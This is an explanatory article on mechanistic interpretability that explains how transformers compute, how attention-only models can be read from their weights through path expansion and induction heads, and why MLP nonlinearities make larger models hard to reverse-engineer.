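# Why MLP layers and depth make transformers hard to reverse-engineer, and what indirect evidence can show about large models

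## What would it mean to reverse-engineer a language model?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Almost all well-known language models use the transformer, a neural network design that turns a sequence of text fragments into a probability for every fragment that could come next. To write a reply, the program picks a fragment, appends it to the text and runs again. Developers choose the architecture, but an automatic training procedure, not a programmer, produces the rules behind the predictions by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the predictions are good. Anyone who has the finished model can inspect all of these numbers, but they come with no explanation of how they produce the predictions.

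Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) likens the numbers that training produces to the program file, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the values the network computes along the way to the contents of memory. A reader can't understand a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, and a reverse engineer has to work that out for every variable, without the names.

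### From token to prediction

A capable model continues the text "Michael Jordan plays" with "basketball". *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) uses this example, adapted from earlier interpretability research, to trace an idealised route through a transformer.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split differs from model to model. For example, one version of Meta's Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Suppose that here each word is one token. The **embedding** is a table with a fixed vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. "Jordan" gets the same vector whether the text is about the athlete, the river or the country.

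That vector is the starting value of the **residual stream**, the running vector at each token position. Three tokens make three streams, side by side. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Small models have streams of a few hundred dimensions, and large ones tens of thousands. A transformer consists of a stack of blocks, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3, and each block usually contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron). If x is the stream at one position, a is what the attention layer adds and m is what the MLP layer adds, then one block performs the update

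x → x + a + m

An attention layer contains several **attention heads**, which work in parallel. A head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one, and heads are the only components that carry anything between positions. For position i, a head computes

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

where the sum runs over the current position and the earlier ones, never later ones. The numbers Aᵢⱼ, which add up to 1, determine how much the head takes from each position j. The matrix W determines which information it takes and in what form it writes that information at the destination. The attention layer's output a is the sum over its heads. In the example, a head at "Jordan" puts nearly all its attention on the previous position and adds to the "Jordan" stream the information that the word before was "Michael".

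An **MLP layer** works on each position separately. It consists of many neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and its output is

m = W₂ σ(W₁ x)

The matrix W₁ gives each neuron a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. Suppose one neuron adds the strengths of the "Michael" and "Jordan" information and subtracts 1. If each strength is either 0 or 1, the neuron gets 1 when both names are there, 0 when only one is, and −1 when neither is. The nonlinear function σ turns negative numbers into zero (many models use a smoother curve with a similar effect). The neuron is now active for "Michael Jordan" and inactive for "Michael Jackson". W₂ holds a fixed output vector for each neuron, which the layer multiplies by the neuron's activity and adds to the stream. If the vector encodes "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player", the layer has added facts about Jordan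 that are not in the text.

These facts are now in the stream at "Jordan", but the prediction has to come from the stream at "plays", so a head in a later layer copies them there. Finally, a matrix called the **unembedding** converts the last vector at "plays" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, without adding anything to the stream. A standard formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the probability of "basketball" is one of the highest.

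Real models are less tidy, but experiments support the outline for some of them. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They found that early MLP layers contribute most to enriching the stream at the last token of a name. At "Joe Montana", the words closest to the stream in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the middle and upper layers, preventing the final position from attending to the name reduced the probability of the right answer by as much as 60%.

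The roles of attention and MLP layers vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran similar tests on 17 models. GPT and Llama models followed the familiar pattern, but in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more to factual recall than the MLP layers did. A mechanism found in one family of transformers may therefore be absent from another, even when both give the same answer.

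### Weights, features and interventions

A **weight** is a number set during training that stays the same for every text, such as an entry of W, W₁ or W₂. An **activation** is a value the model computes for the current text, such as the stream at "Jordan" or the activity of one neuron. The link from Michael Jordan to basketball is stored in the weights even while the model is processing a recipe, but the corresponding activation occurs only when his name appears in the text.

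A **neuron** is one hidden unit of an MLP layer, as in the arithmetic above. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so a neuron often can't be treated like a program variable that stands for one thing. Researchers therefore prefer to speak of **features**. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. Beckmann compares the stream to a set of many sliders, one for each property, which heads and MLP layers adjust.

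Olah concedes that "feature" is surprisingly hard to define. Defining it as a meaningful property that people can put into words excludes properties that a network uses but people do not understand. Defining it as any function of the input is too broad, because an arbitrary mixture such as "car or cat" would count as much as "car". Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation can be decomposed. This avoids both problems but leaves open how to recognise such a unit.

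A **circuit** is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise by treating the whole model as a graph. The nodes are parts such as heads and neurons, the edges are the routes by which one part affects another, and a circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. For "Michael Jordan plays", the idealised circuit consists of two heads, the neuron between them, and the embedding and unembedding at either end.

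An activation can contain a property that the model doesn't use, so researchers test for use by intervening. **Ablation** means removing or neutralising a component and measuring what changes. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the component's usual output as a kind of constant. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts. If a head normally passes on a name, mean ablation keeps the information that there is a name but removes which name it is.

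**Activation patching** is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts that differ only in the landmark, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Patching components that handle English grammar, or the fact that the answer is a place, should make no difference, because both prompts need them equally.

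The direction of the patch matters, as a made-up circuit in the same guide shows. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron responds to the pair. The comparison prompt consists of random words. Patching activations from the random-word run into the "Nobel Peace" run breaks the prediction whether the researcher patches the embeddings, the head or the neuron, so all of these are necessary. In the opposite direction, restoring the head's output in the random-word run doesn't bring "Prize" back, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Only restoring the neuron's output does. Someone who patched only in this second direction would conclude that the circuit was a single neuron.

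### Three aims

Researchers who reverse-engineer a model may have quite different aims. The most demanding is to derive from the weights exactly what the model computes for every input. Olah argues for starting from the weights because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, so no one can check them all, while the weights are a finite description of what the network does with every input. Very large programs are also finite descriptions, and people do eventually come to understand some of them. Transformers with only attention layers allow something close to an exact account, at least when they are very small.

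Interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have recently moved away from trying to understand whole models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but over the past year has turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These changes in priorities don't prove that full understanding is impossible.

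A more modest aim is to explain one behaviour approximately. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They attribute this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others direct attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name.

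The researchers judged the account by three tests: whether the circuit alone performs as well as the full model, whether it includes every component the model uses for the task, and whether it leaves out everything irrelevant. The account did well overall but failed the hardest versions of these tests. It also covers only sentences built from 15 templates and explains only the attention heads. The researchers did not analyse the MLP layers, although the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first.

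The third aim is a well-supported hypothesis about a mechanism. Researchers propose that a certain structure produces a certain ability and ask what else would have to be true if it did. For instance, the structure should form in training when the ability appears, and damaging the structure should damage the ability. Researchers do this without deriving the computation from the weights or tracing it from end to end. Such a hypothesis can cover far larger models and far broader abilities than a circuit for one type of sentence, but something else might explain the same observations.

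*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers first asked whether a model encodes a property, then whether a component causes a behaviour, and then which algorithm connects input and output. For large models, researchers often can't answer the last question, so they have sometimes had to return to studying causes and correlations.

### The problem as researchers put it in 2022

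*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) came from largely the same Anthropic group that had taken apart small attention-only models a few months earlier. The group wrote that its real goal was to reverse-engineer frontier models, the most capable of their time, which often have hundreds of layers and billions or trillions of parameters. The obstacles were these models' depth and their MLP layers, each of which makes it much harder to establish mathematically which circuits a model contains.

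Olsson and colleagues proposed to build an indirect case instead. Researchers would watch structures form while a model learns, disturb the process, and infer from the results how the model probably works. They likened this to neuroscience. A neuroscientist cannot determine a brain region's function from a wiring diagram, but can follow the brain's development, study patients with injuries to that region, perturb brain function in animals, or examine a small selection of neurons. Each method has a rough counterpart in a transformer. Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training, let researchers follow a model's development, and ablation corresponds to injury.

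Olsson and colleagues wanted to use indirect evidence to support a hypothesis about induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and their role in how a model gets better at prediction as it reads further. They called their case circumstantial and warned that subtle confounds could undermine it. They published it anyway, partly because they expected this kind of evidence to become common in interpretability and wanted researchers to report it even when inconclusive.

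## Why can a small attention-only model be read from its weights?

An attention-only model is a transformer trained without MLP layers, so it consists of the embedding, one or more layers of attention heads, and the unembedding. Nearly everything it does is multiplication and addition. Elhage and colleagues rearranged the equations of such models until every part of the formula linked tokens directly to tokens. Their models had at most two layers, typically with 12 heads per layer and a 768-dimensional residual stream.

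This analysis leaves out biases and layer normalisation. Biases, which are constants that a layer adds, can be folded into the weights by giving the stream one extra dimension that always equals 1. Layer normalisation, which standardises the stream before each layer uses it, is mostly a fixed linear operation, and neighbouring weights can absorb that part. The remaining part is a scale factor at each position that varies with the text. It changes how strongly a route through the model contributes, but not which tokens the route connects.

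### Heads add independently

Transformer code usually stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. This is exactly equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding the resulting vectors to the residual stream. Heads in the same layer therefore don't affect one another, so a researcher can study each one alone and add up the results.

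*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) shows this in a very small model. The task is a simplified version of the Mary-and-John problem. The model gets two names, then one of them again, and must predict the name that occurred only once. A model with no attention layer gives each of the six possible names a probability of about 17%. A model with one head gives about 50% to each of the two names in the prompt. A model with two heads in a single layer always predicts the correct name.

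One of the two heads adds roughly equal amounts to the logits of the correct and incorrect names, and the other mainly raises the correct name's logit and lowers the incorrect name's. With invented numbers, if the first head adds 3 to both logits and the second adds 3 to the correct name's and subtracts 3 from the incorrect name's, the totals are 6 and 0. In the trained model, the separation is imperfect because the second head also adds somewhat to both logits.

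### Where to attend and what to copy

In the formula for a head's output, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ, the matrix W is really a product of two smaller ones. The value matrix W_V reduces the stream at the source to a short vector, often of 64 numbers, and the output matrix W_O turns this into a vector that fits the stream at the destination. For all positions at once, the head computes

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

Here x is the set of streams, one vector for each token, and h(x) is the set of vectors that the head adds to them. A is the attention pattern, a square table with a row for every destination and a column for every source. The tensor product ⊗ means that A and W_O W_V act on different sides of x, so A mixes positions while W_O W_V transforms the vector at each position in the same way. The dot means "applied to".

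The attention pattern comes from two other matrices. The query matrix W_Q produces a vector for the destination, the key matrix W_K produces one for each possible source, and their dot product is a score:

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

Softmax exponentiates the scores for a destination and divides them by their sum, which gives the row of A for that destination.

W_Q and W_K thus affect only where the head attends, and W_V and W_O affect only what it moves from there. Elhage and colleagues call these two halves the **QK circuit** and the **OV circuit**. In a one-layer model both become tables over the vocabulary once the embedding W_E and the unembedding W_U are included:

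QK circuit: W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

OV circuit: W_U W_O W_V W_E

Each entry in the QK table is the attention score from one token to another, ignoring position. Each entry in the OV table is how much full attention to one token raises or lowers the logit of another.

### Path expansion

**Path expansion** means multiplying out the formula for the whole model, so that a product with one factor for each layer becomes a sum with one term for each route from input token to output. Elhage and colleagues started with a model that has no layers at all. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it:

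T = W_U W_E

In a transformer with no layers, the map from tokens to logits is T = W_U W_E. This model can't use earlier tokens, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow the current one. W_U W_E is a table of these pairs, or bigrams. In larger models, the same term covers bigrams that the other terms miss, such as "Obama" often following "Barack".

With one attention layer, the stream that reaches the unembedding is the embedding plus the outputs of the heads. The product is "unembedding × (1 + heads) × embedding", and it expands just as a(1 + b)c expands into ac + abc. Writing Aₕ for the attention pattern of head h and Wₕ for its product W_O W_V, the result is

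T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σₕ Aₕ ⊗ W_U Wₕ W_E

Id is the identity, which leaves every position where it is, so the first term is the bigram table again. Each remaining term is one head, with its attention pattern on the left and its OV circuit on the right.

A head's term links three tokens: the source, the destination and the predicted next token. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram, because other text may lie between the source and the destination. In "keep … in mind", the head at "in" attends back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind". Their tables also include "Israel … K", which raises the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset".

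Most of the patterns found in the tables were copying. For example, the tokeniser turns "Ralph" into a single token after a space, but splits it into "R" and "alph" without one, as after an opening quotation mark. Some heads at "R" attend back to an earlier "Ralph" and increase the score for "alph" as the next token.

The tables also explain some of the model's mistakes. One head can't store an arbitrary number for every triple, because its effect is the product of two numbers, one for the source and destination and one for the source and prediction. If a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such unwanted combinations.

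### An eigenvalue test for copying

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues therefore wanted one number that would indicate whether a head copies. They used eigenvalues. If M is the OV table and v is a weighted combination of tokens, then v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ when

M v = λ v

A positive λ means that attending to this combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. Adhikari writes the summary number as

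Σᵢ λᵢ / Σᵢ |λᵢ|

It equals 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. It is around 0 for a random matrix, because positive and negative eigenvalues balance.

For example, a vocabulary might contain only two tokens, "cat" and "cats". If attending to either token adds 2 to that token's logit and 1 to the other's, the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and the number is 1. If attending to either token adds 1 only to the other's logit, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and the number is 0.

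By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copied to a significant degree, which agreed with inspection of the tables. Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token, though. Suppose that attending to "cat" lowers the logit of "cat" by 1 and raises that of "cats" by 2, while attending to "cats" lowers "cat" by 3 and raises "cats" by 4. Both eigenvalues are positive (1 and 2), yet "cat" lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues accept that positive eigenvalues show copying only "on average", but consider them strong evidence of it because they would be unlikely to arise by chance.

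### How far the one-layer account goes

The expansion's only nonlinear step is the softmax inside A. Elhage and colleagues handle it by imagining that the model runs twice, first to record the attention patterns and then with those patterns held fixed. The logits are a linear function of the tokens only when the patterns are fixed.

How much attention a source token receives also depends on the scores of the other source tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "keep" has a score of 2 at the destination "in", and no other token has a comparable score. The head attends almost entirely to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind". Now add an earlier token with a score of 7 and no effect on any logit. The share of attention on "keep" drops below 1%, and the head hardly raises the logit of "mind", although no entry in either table has changed. So a one-layer model is not strictly a sum of independent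 skip-trigrams, even though Elhage and colleagues describe it as an ensemble of bigram and skip-trigram models. They mention the dependence on all the other source tokens in a footnote. To predict what a head will do with a text, one has to combine the scores of every token in it.

Two smaller difficulties are that QK scores for different destinations aren't directly comparable, and that an entry can be zero because another head does the same job. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, or a large database and what it means to query it. The algorithm is fully understood, but there are far too many entries for a person to keep in mind.

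### What a second layer adds

If the heads in the second layer used only the original embeddings, a two-layer model would be a one-layer model with more heads. But they take their input from a stream that already contains the output of the first layer. Adhikari, following Elhage and colleagues, distinguishes three ways in which a later head can use an earlier one:

- **Q-composition:** the earlier head's output passes through the later head's query matrix and changes what the current position looks for.
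- **K-composition:** the output passes through the key matrix and changes which queries an earlier position matches.
- **V-composition:** the output passes through the value matrix and changes what information the later head moves.

V-composition shows up directly in the path expansion. If f runs over the heads of the first layer and g over those of the second, the two-layer model is

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_f A_f ⊗ W_U W_f W_E + Σ_g A_g ⊗ W_U W_g W_E + Σ_g Σ_f A_g A_f ⊗ W_U W_g W_f W_E

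The last sum contains a term for every pair of heads, and the number of such terms grows quickly with depth. Each pair acts like a single head, called a "virtual attention head", with its own attention pattern A_g A_f. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the pair moves information from two tokens back.

A_g hides Q- and K-composition. A second-layer head computes its attention score by comparing two streams, each the sum of an embedding and the outputs of first-layer heads. Multiplying out the comparison gives terms with a first-layer head on the query side, the key side, both or neither. Where a second-layer head attends can therefore depend on what came before a token as well as on the token itself.

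Elhage and colleagues tested whether the virtual heads mattered by removing paths that exist only in the expanded formula. They ran the model once and saved its attention patterns. In a second run they imposed these patterns and saved each head's output without adding it to the stream, which left only the direct path from embedding to unembedding. In a third run they added the saved outputs to the stream, which included paths through one head but not paths through two. Comparing the prediction error between runs showed that the virtual heads contributed little in this model. The second-layer heads, acting individually, contributed most. The test does not measure the importance of Q- and K-composition, because the saved attention patterns already include their effects.

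### An induction head, step by step

The second layer used composition mainly to form **induction heads**. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. After "Mira Voss met Mira", it predicts "Voss".

The following numbers are invented. The text begins with a start marker, and each stream has six numbers. The first three identify the current token: 1 0 0 for "Mira", 0 1 0 for "Voss", 0 0 1 for "met" and all zeros for the start marker. The last three are empty at first.

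In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. Its attention scores depend only on position. Its OV matrices copy the first three numbers in the stream at the source position into the last three at the destination, so the stream at "Voss" contains the information that the previous word was "Mira".

In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at the final "Mira" from the first three numbers of that position's stream. It forms a key at each position from the last three numbers of the stream there, which is K-composition. The score is 5 if the query and key match and 0 if they don't.

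| Position | Token | Current token | Previous token, after layer 1 | Score from position 5 | Attention from position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | Mira | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 3 | Voss | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 5 | 97.4% |
| 4 | met | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 5 | Mira | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 | 0.7% |

The softmax turns a score of 5 into e⁵ ≈ 148 and each score of 0 into 1, so "Voss" gets 148/152 of the attention. Finally, the OV circuit copies the attended words by raising their logits. If full attention to a word adds 6 to its logit, the head adds about 5.8 to "Voss", 0.08 to "Mira" and 0.04 to "met". Among these three words, and ignoring all other paths, "Voss" has a probability of 99%.

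Without the previous-token head, each key would describe only its own token, so the query "Mira" could match the earlier "Mira" but not the word after it. The attention pattern alone would be misleading, because it shows that the induction head attends to "Voss" but not that it does so because of the token before it.

The same kind of reading works for trained weights. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a trained two-layer attention-only transformer in which only four subspaces of the residual stream are ever active, each corresponding directly to the token or position embeddings. For instance, multiplying the first layer's query and key matrices by two position embeddings gives exactly the attention score between those positions.

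### Testing the mechanism

If induction heads match tokens and copy what came next, they should work even on text that makes no sense. To test this, Elhage and colleagues drew tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such text, which is also very unlike the training data. The heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

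The eigenvalue test provided a second check. The mechanism needs a QK circuit that matches a token with itself through the previous-token head, and an OV circuit that copies. Both circuits should have mainly positive eigenvalues, and they did for all the induction heads in the model. Elhage and colleagues considered whether this check was circular, since they had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition. But strong K-composition could just as well have come with negative eigenvalues, and it implies nothing about the OV circuit.

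Induction heads appeared only in models with at least two layers, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) considers a text made of pairs, each a marker followed by a 0 or a 1. One marker is a question mark. The text ends with a second question mark, and the right answer is the digit that followed the first. In a single layer, attention reads each digit's position before that position has any information about the preceding marker. The digits therefore contribute the same sums to the final position whichever digit is the answer, so those sums have to preserve all the digits.

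So in a one-layer model, the product of the number of heads, the embedding dimension and the bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and the embedding dimension can stay fixed, and the precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length. This is why explicit constructions of induction heads, such as the one in *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), use more than one layer. The theorem doesn't rule out a one-layer model that is wide enough for a given text length.

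### The correction and a stricter test

Elhage and colleagues first reported that their two-layer model had only one significant kind of composition, K-composition between a single first-layer head and some second-layer heads. They had measured composition by multiplying the matrices of two heads and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. For K-composition the formula was

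‖W_Qᵀ W_K W_f‖ / (‖W_Qᵀ W_K‖ ‖W_f‖)

where W_Q and W_K belong to the later head, and the size ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

The researchers later found a bug in their software. To save time, it reordered the matrices before computing the size of their product. Reordering is valid for eigenvalues but not for this measure. The resulting number happened to respond strongly to the match that an induction head needs and to filter out other kinds of composition. The corrected figure still shows the link to the previous-token head, but there is more composition than they had reported. In particular, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

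*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports another test that points in the same direction. It used a different two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer, and texts ending in tokens after which induction tends to help predict the next token. Causal scrubbing takes every route through the model that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant and replaces its input with input from another text. If the hypothesis is right, the predictions should stay as good as before. The model's loss, its prediction error, was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text, which left a difference of 0.053 to explain.

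The simple mechanism, with queries and values from the embeddings and keys from the previous-token head, recovered only 35% of this difference. When each claim was tested separately, the one about values recovered 90%, the one about keys 79% and the one about queries 51%. The heads used the last three tokens when matching, rather than just one. They also used first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token anywhere in the text. Adding both to the mechanism recovered 91%. A more specific version, which treats those first-layer heads as attending only to the current token, recovered 86%.

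## Why does the same method fail on MLP layers?

Path expansion works because a linear layer's response to a sum of inputs is the sum of its responses to each of them. This is not true of an MLP layer. If x is the residual stream at one position, the layer adds

m = W_out σ(W_in x)

where W_in and W_out are the matrices written W₁ and W₂ earlier. Without the nonlinear function σ, they would multiply out to a single matrix, W_out W_in, and the layer would be one more factor to expand.

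Most current language models use a gated version, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights:

m = W_out (Wx ⊙ σ(Vx))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. Each neuron in a gated layer takes two weighted sums of the stream, applies σ to one and multiplies the result by the other. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) note in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* that gated layers perform better than plain ones with the same number of parameters. The function σ is an obstacle to path expansion in both kinds of layer.

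### Where the expansion stops

The matrices on either side of σ cause no difficulty. For a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer, Elhage and colleagues expanded the formula as far as the neurons' inputs:

Id ⊗ W_in W_E + Σₕ Aₕ ⊗ W_in Wₕ W_E

This is the formula for the logits of a one-layer attention-only model, with W_in in place of the unembedding. The first term is a table of how much each token raises or lowers each neuron's input at the token's own position. The other terms do the same for tokens that a head attends to. After σ, the product W_U W_out gives the effect of each neuron's activity on each logit, so the only step without such a table is σ itself, which turns a neuron's input into its activity.

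Suppose σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and two routes lead to a neuron. The current token's embedding contributes 3, and an attention head contributes −2. Taken separately, these inputs would produce outputs of 3 and 0, which sum to 3. But the neuron receives their sum, 3 − 2 = 1, and outputs 1.

The effect of the head's −2 depends on what the embedding contributes. It lowers the output by 2 when the embedding contributes 3, by 1 when the embedding contributes 1, and not at all when the embedding contributes −1. An OV table has fixed entries, so it has no counterpart for routes through an MLP layer, where the effect of one input depends on all the others.

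In an example from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, activation patching on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates another feature on the far side of an MLP layer. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish feature is active in other texts where the later one isn't. The measured strength of the connection depends partly on the slope of the MLP layer, which changes with the input.

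Attention is nonlinear too, but all of its nonlinearity is in the attention pattern, which has one number for each source token. A researcher can see from the pattern that the head at "in" attends to "keep", and then treat the rest of the head as linear. The equivalent for an MLP layer is a list of active neurons, which explains little unless someone knows what each neuron stands for.

### Freezing the neurons

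A ReLU layer also becomes linear if a researcher holds its on/off pattern fixed. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. Then

m = W_out D W_in x

and with D fixed, the three matrices multiply out to one. This is the counterpart of freezing the attention patterns. In a model with a 768-dimensional stream and 3,072 neurons per layer, though, D has 3,072 on/off entries for every position and every layer, and it changes with the input.

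In principle, 3,072 switches have 2³⁰⁷² settings, which is more than 10⁹²⁴. The layer can't reach all of them. Each neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible inputs and inactive on the other, and the boundaries of all the neurons together divide the space into regions, with one on/off pattern each. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the standard formula for N neurons and d input dimensions, if the boundaries have no special alignment:

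number of regions = C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of N. With three neurons and two dimensions, the boundaries are three lines, which divide a plane into 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, not 8. With 3,072 neurons and 768 dimensions, there are more than 10⁷⁴⁸ regions. Even a flat two-dimensional slice through the input space crosses about 4.7 million. Real texts reach only a tiny fraction of all these regions, but that still leaves far too many linear maps to list and read, as we can with the tables of an attention-only model.

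Smooth functions, which most current models use, don't have such regions at all. For these, Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze part of the function instead. A common choice is Swish, which multiplies the input z by a factor between 0 and 1:

Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z)

If the sigmoid factor is held at its value for the current text, the function multiplies its input by a constant. Golden did this for the activation functions, normalisation layers and attention patterns of Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other models with up to 70 billion parameters. This gave one matrix for each input token, and together the matrices reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million.

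The match holds only for that exact input. At z = 2 the sigmoid factor is 0.88, so both Swish and its frozen version give 1.76. At z = −2 the frozen version gives −1.76, but Swish gives −0.24. The frozen version is inaccurate even for small changes, because near z = 2 Swish rises by 1.09 per unit, not 0.88. The ordinary derivative describes small changes correctly, but multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, not 1.76.

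Golden therefore had to compute new matrices for every text, but these matrices can still help explain a single prediction. For example, Llama 3.2 3B continues "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most", and the strongest output directions of its matrices for that text corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "one".

Some MLP layers are close to linear in practice. Balogh (*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, 2026) used 10,000 tokens to fit the best single linear map from each layer's inputs to its outputs, then replaced one layer at a time with its map. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 3.7%. In the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of openly available models, the smallest increase was 1.9%, but replacing the first layer raised perplexity by 513%.

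Balogh found no simple rule for when the nonlinearity matters. In one layer of GPT-2 Medium, it seemed to matter for 221 tokens on a sample of Wikipedia text. Of these, 149 appeared often enough in other Wikipedia articles to test again, and it still seemed to matter for only 47. Whether it mattered depended on the surrounding text rather than the token. A linear map that predicts well on average can therefore fail in the contexts where the nonlinearity matters.

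### Why researchers can't leave MLP layers out

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. If the residual stream has d dimensions, the query, key, value and output matrices of an attention layer have d² entries each, or 4d² in total. An MLP layer with 4d neurons has two matrices of 4d² entries each, or 8d² in total.

Elhage and colleagues point out that researchers can understand even less than the remaining third of a model without accounting for the MLP layers, because many heads use what those layers have added to the stream. The QK and OV tables of such a head are computed from the token embeddings, so they describe only part of its input. Full-sized models contain some circuits made only of heads and embeddings, and the earlier method still works on those.

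### An MLP layer that adds numbers

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, tried to explain an entire MLP layer in a small transformer trained on one task. The model adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and gives the remainder after division by 59, so 40 and 30 make 11. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into this layer and what comes out, but only by running it on all the inputs. Yip and colleagues wanted to know how the layer computes its outputs from its inputs. They used a version of the model with constant attention, which leaves the 512 ReLU neurons as its only nonlinearity.

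The model represents each number as a point on a circle, like an hour on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 1 o'clock is at 30° and 3 o'clock is at 90°. To add 1 and 3, the model averages the two points, which gives a midpoint in the direction of 60°. The MLP layer then doubles this angle to 120°, which is 4 o'clock, the sum. The actual model does this on several circles at once. In the main model that Yip and colleagues studied, the numbers from 0 to 58 wind around these circles 12, 18, 21 and 22 times.

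Let a and b be the inputs, c a possible answer, and k the angle between neighbouring numbers on one of the circles. Each neuron has its own phase φ, a fixed angle that its input weights determine. Up to a scale factor, its activity is

ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)]

and the neuron adds to the logit of c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φ). The phase on the output side is twice the phase on the input side, which Yip and colleagues found to hold almost exactly in the trained weights. The phases of the neurons are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over all the neurons approximates an integral:

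∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running over the full circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles with which students approximate the area under a curve. No neuron has to stand for anything in particular, yet the layer as a whole has a clear explanation.

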